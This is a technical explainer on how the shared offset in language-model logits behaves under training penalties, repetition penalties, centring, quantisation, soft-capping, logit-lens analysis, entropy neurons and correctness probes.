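z-loss = 0.0001 × LSE(z)².

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) says the penalty is meant to improve stability by discouraging the values entering the final softmax from growing too large. This is a numerical purpose, unrelated to recording how much the model knows.

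The derivative of z-loss with respect to z_i is 0.0002 × LSE(z) × p_i, where LSE is the log-sum-exp. Unlike the cross-entropy derivatives, these don't sum to zero. For the toy model, whose log-sum-exp is 4.30, they add up to 0.00086. This is tiny compared with cross-entropy derivatives such as −0.8, but cross-entropy has no effect on the logits' common level, so even a small penalty can move it. The penalty also changes the gaps between logits, because its derivative is largest for the most probable tokens.

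The penalty is smallest when the log-sum-exp is zero, not when the offset is zero. Since the log-sum-exp is the sum of the offset, log K and KL(u||p), as the previous section showed, the offset must then be −(log K + KL(u||p)), which is −10.8 or lower for GPT-2's vocabulary. Each logit then equals its token's log-probability. If a model met this target exactly, its raw logits would have a clear meaning in every context, but they would add no information to the probabilities.

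Machine translation systems once had to query a language model millions of times per job, and summing the exponentials over the whole vocabulary for each query was too slow. Researchers therefore added a training penalty on the squared log-sum-exp, which pushed it towards zero, so that they could skip the sum and use raw scores as approximate log-probabilities. Models trained this way are called self-normalised.

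In *On the Accuracy of Self-Normalized Log-Linear Models*, Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015) studied how much the shortcut reduces accuracy for a simpler class of models, in which the scores are linear in fixed features of the input. The loss is small if a model's predictions are all close to uniform or all close to certain, but it can be large if they are a mixture of the two. In one of their examples, with two outputs and three inputs, the only choice of weights that keeps the log-sum-exp constant makes the model ignore the input. The log-sum-exp depends on how concentrated each prediction is, and the model may not be flexible enough to cancel that variation with the offset.

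Z-loss uses the same formula as self-normalisation but with a small coefficient, so a model trained with it may be only partly self-normalised. Researchers can also train image classifiers to produce different log-sum-exps for familiar and unfamiliar images, so that the value helps distinguish the two.

### Repetition penalties and the largest logit

*Baichuan 2* (2023), the report on two language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, describes a penalty on the largest logit instead, equal to 0.0002 times its square. The penalty's gradient acts only on that logit, so it changes the differences between logits as well as their common level.

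The developers added it because of a problem with the repetition penalty, which many text-generation programs use to stop models repeating themselves. The penalty divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a number such as 1.3 if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. Its effect therefore changes when a constant is added to every logit. Suppose "cat" has already appeared and the other two words have not. Dividing its logit of 3.95 by 1.3 gives 3.04, still above the 2.69 of "dog", so "cat" remains the most probable token. If we first add ten to every logit, the penalty lowers "cat" from 13.95 to 10.73, below the 12.69 of "dog".

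Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, measured how often this matters. Five models each continued 200 short passages from Wikipedia, always choosing the most probable token. Hollows ran each model twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a repetition penalty, each model's two runs matched on all 40,000 tokens. With a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed. These percentages exaggerate how often the shift changed a choice, since two texts stay different once they have diverged. But on four of the five models, the median first difference came within the first ten tokens.

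Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits removed all the differences. So the offset can affect what a user sees when software reads raw logits after training.

### Removing the shared component during training

If the mean unembedding vector doesn't affect the predictions, developers should be able to remove it without harm. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) tested this in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* while looking for a fix for output-logit divergence, in which the logits grow without limit and training breaks down.

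They compared an unmodified baseline with four alternatives:

- µ-centring subtracts the mean unembedding vector from every row after each training step.
- µ-loss penalises the squared length of the mean vector.
- Z-loss penalises the squared log-sum-exp.
- Soft-capping squeezes each logit into a fixed range.

The experiments covered five model sizes, from 16 million to 221 million parameters, and seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, with and without weight tying. These 70 settings took 350 training runs in total. Each run used 13.1 billion tokens and no weight decay, which would also have restrained the logits.

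The table gives results for the largest models. The lowest loss is the best result at any learning rate. Sensitivity is the average amount by which the loss exceeds that value across all seven learning rates, so lower numbers mean more stable training.

| Method | Lowest loss, untied | Sensitivity, untied | Lowest loss, tied | Sensitivity, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.05 | 0.412 | 3.00 | 0.330 |
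| µ-centring | 3.05 | 0.061 | 3.01 | 0.066 |
| µ-loss | 3.05 | 0.056 | 3.00 | 0.058 |
| Z-loss | 3.05 | 0.109 | 3.00 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 3.04 | 0.073 | 3.00 | 0.055 |

Removing the shared component, which sets the offset to exactly zero in every context, made almost no difference to the loss at the best learning rate. If the offset had contained anything useful for prediction, removing it should have raised the loss.

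As expected, centring held the mean logit at zero and left the spread of the logits the same as in the baseline wherever the baseline trained successfully. At high learning rates, the baseline's mean logit diverged and its largest logits became extremely large, while µ-centring and µ-loss kept both stable. Z-loss restrained the largest logit less effectively and held the mean below zero, which is consistent with its target of zero for the log-sum-exp.

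Stollenwerk and colleagues also give a theorem on when centring lowers the upper limit on the size of the logits. Its condition held in all 35 untied baseline runs and in 31 of the 35 tied ones. The proof assumes that the maximum of a sum of two terms equals the sum of their maxima, which can be false when those maxima occur at different tokens, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

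The improvement in stability seems to come from rounding. In an untied model, the mean vector affects neither the probabilities nor any gradient, so in exact arithmetic the baseline and the centred model would follow the same path through training, apart from the shared vector. But these models used bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers.

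A very large offset can damage the predictions because rounding distorts the differences between the logits. If 300 is added to each of the toy model's centred logits, (1.07, −0.19, −0.88), bfloat16 rounds the results to 302, 300 and 300. Softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 instead of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. In exact arithmetic, centring could not have helped the untied models, so rounding presumably explains the improvement.

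### Changing the offset after training

Developers can also change the shared component of a finished model. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) do this in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* to shrink the unembedding matrix, which is slow to read from memory when the vocabulary is large. They store each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, rounding it to one of about 16 levels.

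One method for rounding the unembedding matrix first subtracts a multiple t of the mean unembedding vector from every row. At t = 0 the matrix is unchanged, and at t = 1 it is centred. For ordinary softmax models, every value of t gives the same predictions before rounding, so the component shared by all rows cannot be determined from the probabilities. A numerical check found divergences from the original of no more than about one part in a billion. The rounding errors depend on t, so the method tries 14 values and keeps the one whose rounded matrix best reproduces the original predictions on separate text.

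For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the simplest rounding method produced a KL divergence of 1.23 from the original predictions. Centring before rounding reduced it to 0.81, and the best value, t = 4, reduced it to 0.35. The method had little effect on models that already tolerated rounding well, such as Gemma 3.

Setting t = 4 subtracts four times the mean vector, which leaves a new mean vector of −3 times the original, so every offset changes sign and triples in size. In the toy model, the hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 2) have offsets of 2.88 and 2.76. After the change, their offsets are −8.64 and −8.28, so the context that had the higher offset now has the lower one. Before rounding, the two versions of the model give exactly the same probabilities for every prompt, but ranking prompts by offset as a measure of confidence would give opposite orders in the two versions.

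### Soft-capping

This freedom depends on softmax receiving the logits directly. Some models, including Google's Gemma 2, first apply a soft cap, which replaces each logit z with

c × tanh(z / c),

where c is 30 by default. The function tanh barely changes small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones, so capped logits stay between −30 and 30. Adding a constant before the cap compresses large logits more than small ones, and the differences between them change. The table shows the effect on the toy model's logits of 3.95, 2.69 and 2.00.

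| Added to every logit before the cap | Capped logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.93, 2.68, 2.00 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 10 | 13.02, 11.98, 11.40 | 0.65, 0.23, 0.13 |
| 30 | 24.35, 23.90, 23.65 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |

Adding 30 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.47, much as a higher temperature would. Gemma 4 also has a soft cap, so to apply their method to it, Kadav and colleagues had to compute the part of the offset they had removed and add it back to every logit before the cap. The predictions then matched the original ones almost exactly.

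In a soft-capped model, cross-entropy does constrain the common level of the uncapped logits. Its gradient multiplies each p_i − y_i by the slope of the cap at that logit, and the products generally don't sum to zero. The offset before the cap therefore affects how spread out the output probabilities are, but this doesn't show that the offset measures how much evidence the model has seen.

### Comparing raw logits within and between models

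As long as a model's weights stay fixed, anyone can reproduce its raw logits and compare them across prompts. Part of each logit is the dot product of the hidden state and the mean unembedding vector, and a test on questions with known answers could show whether this dot product predicts when the model answers correctly.

The result of such a test would apply only to one particular set of weights. Adding a fixed number to every logit in every context, as in Hollows's experiment, shifts all the readings equally and preserves their order. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts each reading by an amount that depends on the hidden state, so it can create or destroy a correlation between the readings and correctness without changing any answer.

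The variation within a single model can be large. In the smallest GPT-2, Hollows found that the deciles of the largest logit ran from roughly −230 to +150 across positions in the text. The log-probability of the top token can vary by at most 10.8, since its probability must be at least 1/50,257. Nearly all of that 380-point range therefore comes from the log-sum-exp, so sorting GPT-2's predictions by their largest logit would mostly sort them by log-sum-exp, which has little to do with how probable the top token is.

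Raw logits from different models have no common zero. Hollows measured a median largest logit of −161.4 in the smallest GPT-2, 13.3 in GPT-2 large, and 24.8 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for writing code. These differences reflect the component shared by all of a model's logits as well as its predictions. Checkpoints from one training run have a similar problem, because Adam keeps moving the mean vector between them.

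Suppose a developer trusts any prediction whose largest logit exceeds 15. This rule would accept at least half of the predictions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and reject at least half of those from GPT-2 large. Adding ten to every logit in GPT-2 large would raise its median largest logit to 23.3, so the rule would accept at least half of its predictions too, even though every probability would stay the same.

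## Reading raw logits layer by layer with the logit lens

The logit lens produces a set of logits for every layer of a model, letting researchers follow a prediction as it forms. Each layer's logits have a different shared offset, so a token's raw logit can rise from one layer to the next while its probability falls.

### An offset at every layer

Write h_ℓ for the hidden state after layer ℓ, W for the unembedding matrix, and norm for the model's final normalisation. The lens computes

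lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(h_ℓ)).

The vector inside the softmax contains the layer's logits. Their offset has the same form as at the final layer. Writing w̄ for the mean unembedding vector, and leaving out any output bias,

offset at layer ℓ = w̄ · norm(h_ℓ).

The vector w̄ is the same at every layer, and the normalisation gives all hidden states a similar length, so the offset changes mainly because the hidden state turns towards or away from w̄. As the previous section explained, cross-entropy does not constrain w̄, so these turns need not be related to the prediction.

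The first logit-lens plots, in *interpreting GPT*, show GPT-2's top guess at each layer, coloured by its raw logit. The essay notes that these logits tend to increase steadily as the model settles on a good guess. That may reflect growing confidence, but a constant added to all the logits would produce the same colours if it grew from layer to layer. The essay also plots two measures that such a constant doesn't affect: the rank of the final guess at each layer, and the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one.

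Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo". The lens gives these tokens logits of (12, 10, 8) at one layer and (15, 14.5, 12) at the next.

| Reading | First layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of Paris | 12 | 15 |
| Offset | 10 | 13.83 |
| Centred logit of Paris | 2 | 1.17 |
| Logit of Paris minus logit of Rome | 2 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability of Paris | −0.14 | −0.50 |
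| Probability of Paris | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The raw logit of Paris rises by 3, but its probability falls from 0.87 to 0.60. The offset rises by 3.83 and the centred logit falls by 0.83, for a net rise of 3. A plot coloured by raw logits would show growing support for Paris, although the prediction has moved towards Rome.

Even the direction of the trend depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Subtracting four times w̄ from every row of the unembedding matrix, as Kadav and colleagues did for Phi-4-mini, would change the two offsets to −30 and −41.5. The raw logit of Paris would then fall from −28 to about −40, but the probabilities at each layer would not change.

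### Direct logit attribution

Researchers also use logits to measure how much each part of a model contributes to a prediction. The hidden state at the last layer is a sum of vectors, one from each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), one from each feed-forward layer, and one from the input. Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into matching parts. If a component adds the vector c, and the final normalisation divides by s, the component's contribution to the logit of token i is

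w_i · c / s,

where w_i is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, including the learned weights of the normalisation.

Suppose that without a certain attention head, the logits for Paris, Rome and Oslo would be 13, 12.5 and 10, and that the head adds 2 to each of them. Its direct logit attribution score is 2 for all three cities, but the probability of Paris is 0.60 with or without it. A different head that added 2 to the Paris logit alone would get the same score for Paris while raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.92.

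The method also introduces error by treating s as fixed, although each component helps to determine it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error on 1,000 passages. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared its attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they removed the head's output and recomputed the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work with a fixed s.

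Correcting this error does not remove the offset. In the retrained model, a head that adds 2 to every logit would still get an exact score of 2 for Paris unless the researcher also centred the logits or compared two tokens.

### Ways to remove the offset

The simplest remedy is to use the difference between two logits. The vector for Paris minus Rome is w_Paris − w_Rome, in which w̄ cancels, so the head that adds 2 to every logit scores zero. But the difference also misses any effect that the two tokens share. A head that detects that the answer is a capital city might add 2 to the logits for Paris, Rome and Oslo and nothing to those for the thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary. This could change the prediction greatly, yet the head would also score zero.

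Such a head shows up in centred logits, because they compare each token's logit with the average over the whole vocabulary. When s is fixed, the contributions of all the components to a centred logit also add up to its total. Centred logits share the weakness described earlier for the clr, which is that a component can raise the centred logit of Paris merely by lowering the logits of thousands of absurd continuations.

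Log-probabilities avoid that problem, but they are not additive. Suppose all three cities start with a logit of zero, and two identical components each add 2 to Paris. The first component raises the log-probability of Paris by 0.86, from −1.10 to −0.24. The second raises it by only 0.20, to −0.04. The contribution we assign to each component therefore depends on the order in which we add them, even though they are identical.

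Researchers can also centre the unembedding matrix first, by subtracting w̄ from each row. The offset is then zero at every layer, so both the lens and direct logit attribution produce centred logits. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, centres the matrix by default.

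Those defaults have since changed. In TransformerLens 3.0, the new recommended loading method keeps the original weights and centres them only if the user switches on a compatibility mode. Two researchers who load the same model with the library can therefore get different raw logits if they use different loading methods, though their log-probabilities will agree apart from rounding.

Centring deletes the offset, so anyone who wants to test whether the offset predicts correct answers has to record it first. In a model with a soft cap, centring can also change the predictions, as the previous section showed.

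### Distributions that a model may not use

These remedies don't fix another weakness of the lens. Softmax turns the lens's logits into a probability distribution at every layer and removes the arbitrary constant, but the model itself computes such a distribution only at the end. An earlier layer's hidden state goes to another layer, which may use it in a way that has little to do with the unembedding matrix.

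*interpreting GPT* illustrates this with imaginary models that perform the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. The rotations would preserve all the information and the models' output could be identical to GPT-2's, but the lens would return nonsense. The essay suggests that real models tend to keep the same coordinates because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

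*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

They also measured whether the lens systematically favours some tokens. For each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. The KL divergence between the two was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, was 0.0068 bits. Centring the logits would not reduce the lens's bias, because centring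 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Such a bias makes it hard to interpret the sequence of distributions as a belief that changes with evidence. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. If the lens always gives too little probability to certain tokens, we can predict, without knowing anything about the text, that their probability will rise in later layers.

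### The tuned lens and later lenses

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. For each layer, it learns a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ that translate the hidden state into the form that the last layer would produce:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Training adjusts the tuned lens's A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the constant added to all the lens's logits at each layer. The tuned lens's raw logits are therefore no safer to compare across layers than those of the ordinary lens.

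The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its distributions predicted the next token better in models of up to 20 billion parameters. To check whether the tuned lens used the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed the same directions inside the model and measured the change in the model's own output. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89.

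Belrose and colleagues also compared the directions of the two changes, using Aitchison's geometry. They subtracted one distribution from another by subtracting their log-probabilities and renormalising, so the offset did not affect the comparison. They weighted each token by its probability in the model's final output so that thousands of unlikely tokens would not dominate, as they would with the ordinary clr. The lens and the model changed in more similar directions at later layers, and the similarity was somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

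The tuned lens also has problems in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the tuned lens's top predictions there are mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens's are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. A high probability at an early layer may therefore depend more on the choice of lens than on the model's confidence.

How early a prediction settles is also only weakly linked to whether it is correct. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer after which the top guess stopped changing, and correlated this depth with whether the answer was wrong. Across models and datasets, 97% of the correlations were positive, so wrong answers tended to settle later. But 80% were below 0.3, too weak for depth alone to identify many errors.

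More recent work has moved away from predicting the next token. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change to the hidden state at each layer affects the last layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ for each layer, and the lens is

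Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens. The formula also has an offset, w̄ · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ), which softmax again discards.

When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five in one demonstration, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done" at middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this as an advantage over the tuned lens, which tends to skip intermediate ideas and show the final answer because it is trained to match the model's final output.

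But the probability of "halfway" under the Jacobian lens reflects how much such a hidden state tends to make that word more likely, on average over many contexts, not the model's probability of writing it next. A reading of 0.9 would not depend on an arbitrary constant, but it still would not be confidence in any of the three senses used here.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are single units in the last feed-forward layer that have unusually large output weights. Their direct effect is to add nearly the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the softmax output, yet they have a large effect on confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains that they act through the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size.

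Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4 that doesn't directly affect any logit. The total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation then scales the vector back to its standard length, so the part that affects the logits shrinks to three fifths of its former size. Logits of (12, 10, 8) for Paris, Rome and Oslo become (7.2, 6, 4.8), and the probability of Paris falls from 0.87 to 0.72.

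Confidence falls because the gaps between neighbouring logits shrink from 2 to 1.2, as they would at a higher temperature. The order of the tokens stays the same. The offset also falls, from 10 to 6, but this has no effect on confidence, so adding 4 back to every logit would leave Paris at 0.72. A researcher who looked only at raw logits might mistakenly attribute the change to the falling offset.

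Entropy neurons are possible in GPT-2 Small because about a dozen directions in its 768-dimensional hidden state have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. They centred the unembedding matrix before the analysis, so a direction that raised every logit equally would also count as having no effect.

To test the explanation, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect on loss. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia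 and Gemma, so other mechanisms matter more in those two models.

The largest effect appeared when GPT-2 Small read a passage of 100 tokens twice. The model became much more confident during the repetition because it could copy the next token from the first occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by as much as 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong.

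Direct logit attribution would miss most of this because it holds the divisor s fixed. These findings also concern output probability, not the strength of the evidence behind a prediction. A neuron that makes the model's output less confident can improve calibration without encoding how many relevant examples were in the training data.

Baroni and colleagues confirmed the role of the normalisation by replacing its variable divisor with a constant in GPT-2 and briefly retraining the model. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the retrained version. Retraining a comparison model that kept its normalisation weakened the neurons but did not disable them.

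Without the variable divisor, GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this, because the rest of the network also had to adapt to the missing normalisation.

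Base models often differ in confidence from versions trained further to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the two have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so something other than these neurons must cause the difference.

### TriLens

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logit lens can help to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or unsupported, without the constant that softmax ignores. It applies the lens at every layer to three vectors: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward layer, and the hidden state. It records only the entropy of each resulting distribution, which gives 84 numbers for a model with 28 layers. A small trained classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is a hallucination.

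Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the entropy, so TriLens cannot use that constant at any layer. Its results measure how much the probabilities at intermediate layers reveal about the model's chance of being correct.

Yang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions, each with up to 10,000 examples. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the four sets. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 50% is chance. Output entropy uses only the model's final distributions and needs no training. ICR Probe, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, trains a classifier on measures of how each layer updates the hidden state.

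| Model | Output entropy | ICR Probe | TriLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 78% | 89% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 76% | 91% |

TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, where a classifier trained directly on hidden states reached 83% and TriLens reached 81%.

The comparison with output entropy favours TriLens, because only TriLens was trained on labelled answers. Its advantage over ICR Probe is stronger evidence, since both used the same type of classifier. TriLens had three times as many inputs, but when Yang and colleagues repeated the hidden state's entropies three times, the results barely changed. With a simpler linear classifier, those entropies alone gave an average AUROC of 81%, and adding the entropies of the attention and feed-forward outputs raised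 it to 88%.

The classifiers also worked on question sets they had not been trained on, though less well. When Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one set and tested it on another, its average AUROC was 85%, compared with 74% for ICR Probe. The layer whose entropy best separated right from wrong answers varied by model and question set, so no single layer's entropy works as a general measure of confidence.

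These results hold whether or not the lens's distributions are predictions that the model acts on. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the distribution for an isolated attention or feed-forward output as a prediction of the next token. The entropy of such a distribution can still be useful if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and the classifier learns from labelled examples what each entropy value indicates.

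TriLens shows that good detection on these questions doesn't require the offset, but including it might still improve detection. To test this, one could add each layer's offset to the classifier's inputs (28 more numbers for a 28-layer model) and see whether the AUROC on new questions rises.

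## What trained probes can recover

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score has a meaning that a language model's raw logits lack. If the labels record which answers were right, training on them determines the score's absolute level as well as how it ranks answers. Researchers can then compare the resulting probabilities with how often the model's answers are right.

### A score with a fixed zero

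The usual probe is a logistic regression. It takes the dot product of the hidden state h with a learned vector v, adds a bias b, and turns the resulting score s into a probability:

s = v · h + b

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

Suppose a probe on the toy model has v = (0.3, −0.2) and b = 0.1. For the hidden state (2, 1), the score s is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. This is a softmax over two logits, s for "correct" and a constant 0 for "incorrect". Softmax gives the same probability for (0.5, 0) and (10.5, 10), but because the probe's second logit is fixed at 0, adding 10 to s raises the probability from 0.62 to above 0.9999.

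Training also affects the level of the score. The derivative of the probe's loss with respect to s is P − y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no derivative from another score cancels it. If the bias isn't penalized, these derivatives sum to zero over the training examples once training has converged, so the average predicted probability equals the share of right answers among those examples. This doesn't guarantee that answers given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, which researchers have to check on new questions.

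In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added one extra logit to a model, independent of the token logits, and trained it to give the probability that the model knew the answer to a question. Adding ten to every token logit would leave this prediction unchanged. The researchers also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

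### Reading the offset from a hidden state

The offset is w̄ · h, where w̄ is the mean unembedding vector, so a linear probe with weight vector v = w̄ recovers it exactly. A probe trained to predict correct answers can therefore use the offset if it helps, and the training labels determine whether a high offset counts for or against an answer.

A successful probe shows that information is available in a hidden state, not that the model uses it. The last step, softmax, doesn't use the offset, which *Complete or Sparse* (2026) also proves as a lemma.

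Pushing the hidden state along w̄ changes the probabilities only because it changes the centred logits as well as the offset. In the toy model, adding w̄, (1.0, 0.88), to the hidden state raises the offset from 2.88 to 4.65 and the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.84. Adding 1.77 directly to every logit raises the offset by the same amount but leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.70.

### Hidden states, raw logits and centred logits

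A researcher can train a probe on hidden states, on raw logits or on centred logits. The difference between the last two looks like a direct test of the offset. If a linear probe gives the logit of token i the weight a_i, its score (leaving out the bias) is

sum of a_i z_i = sum of a_i (z_i − offset) + (sum of a_i) × offset.

A probe on raw logits can use the offset as well as the centred logits. If its weights sum to zero, its output doesn't depend on the offset.

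However, this test is weaker than it looks when the input covers the whole vocabulary, because the centred logits of one network with known weights usually determine the offset. The largest GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a hidden state of only 1,600 numbers, so the centred logits are normally more than enough to recover the hidden state. In the toy model, the centred rows are (0.5, 0.07) for "cat", (0, −0.19) for "dog" and (−0.5, 0.12) for "fish". The centred logit of "dog" is −0.19, so the second entry of the hidden state must be 1. The centred logit of "cat" is 1.07, so the first entry must be 2. With both entries known, the offset can be calculated as 2.88.

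This is consistent with the earlier result that probabilities alone don't determine the offset. That result applies when we don't know which network produced the probabilities, but here we know the network's weights.

A linear probe on all the centred logits can thus usually express everything that one on all the raw logits can. If the probe on raw logits did better, the cause would probably be practical, such as too few training examples, a penalty on large probe weights, or rounding. Rounding matters because directions that barely affect the logits, like those Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, are hard to recover accurately.

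Comparing probes with and without the offset is more informative when their other inputs are only a few logits, or a summary such as the largest one. A gain from adding the offset would show that, in this network, the hidden state's component along w̄ helps predict correct answers beyond what those inputs provide. But components along other directions might help just as much, so a fair test would add some of them in place of the offset and compare the gains.

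In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information reaches a small set of logits. They showed three vision-language models images of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in the predicted number of background objects.

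| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Error in background count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Two logits, "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

Fedzechkina and colleagues counted between 33 and 41 layers in the models, so fewer than a hundred logits were enough to recover the object's colour as well as the best hidden state did. A probe on a few hundred logits still predicted the background less accurately than one on hidden states. They did not test centred logits, so we can't tell from these results how much the offset contributed.

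### Networks with the same probabilities

The offset is only part of what the probabilities leave open. We can also change the hidden state itself. Let G be any invertible matrix and c any vector, and replace the hidden state and each row of the unembedding matrix with

h′ = G h

w_i′ = (G⁻¹)ᵀ w_i + c.

Each logit then becomes w_i · h + c · h′. The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

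For example, let G halve the first entry of the toy model's hidden state and double the second, turning (2, 1) into (1, 2). Each row's first entry doubles and its second halves, so the rows become (3.0, 0.475), (2.0, 0.345) and (1.0, 0.5), and the logits are still 3.95, 2.69 and 2.00. Adding c = (1, 1) to every row then raises all three logits by 3.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that, for a broad family of models and given sufficiently diverse data, learned representations are determined up to an invertible linear map. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give a version for softmax outputs that includes the common shift. They assume that the hidden states and the differences between unembedding rows each span the whole space. If two such networks always give the same probabilities, their logits for each input differ only by a constant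 shared across tokens. Subtracting one token's logit from the others removes that constant, and the remaining differences determine the matrix G and offset c that map one network's hidden states to the other's.

They also checked the symmetry numerically. They generated a random matrix for 10 outputs and 1,000 random hidden states with 32 entries, then applied 100 random changes of this kind. The largest change in any probability was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. This confirms that the changes preserve the probabilities, but it can't test the harder claim that no other changes do. The differences between 10 rows span at most nine dimensions, so the example doesn't meet the theorem's condition for hidden states with 32 entries. Language models can easily meet this condition because they have far more tokens than hidden dimensions.

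The right choice of c can turn the offset into a trained probe. Suppose we leave the hidden states unchanged and add c = v − w̄ to every unembedding row, where v is the correctness probe's weight vector. The mean row becomes v, so the offset becomes v · h, which is the probe's score without its bias (0.4 in the toy model). The new offset ranks answers exactly as the probe does, although every output probability is unchanged.

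### Which probes respect the symmetry

A linear probe has a counterpart in every equivalent network. For the changed hidden state (1, 2), the weights (0.6, −0.1) with the same bias of 0.1 again give a score of 0.5. Lee and Kondor argue that any family of probes meant to reveal what a network represents should include such counterparts. Otherwise, the same information could seem easy to read in one set of coordinates and unreadable in another.

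Among families of continuous functions that are closed under addition and scaling and have finitely many free coefficients, only the full sets of polynomials up to some fixed degree stay the same when the coordinates change (apart from the trivial family containing only zero). Linear probes are the simplest useful case, followed by quadratic probes, which can also multiply pairs of entries. A probe restricted to a few chosen entries or products generally lacks this property, because the restriction depends on the coordinates.

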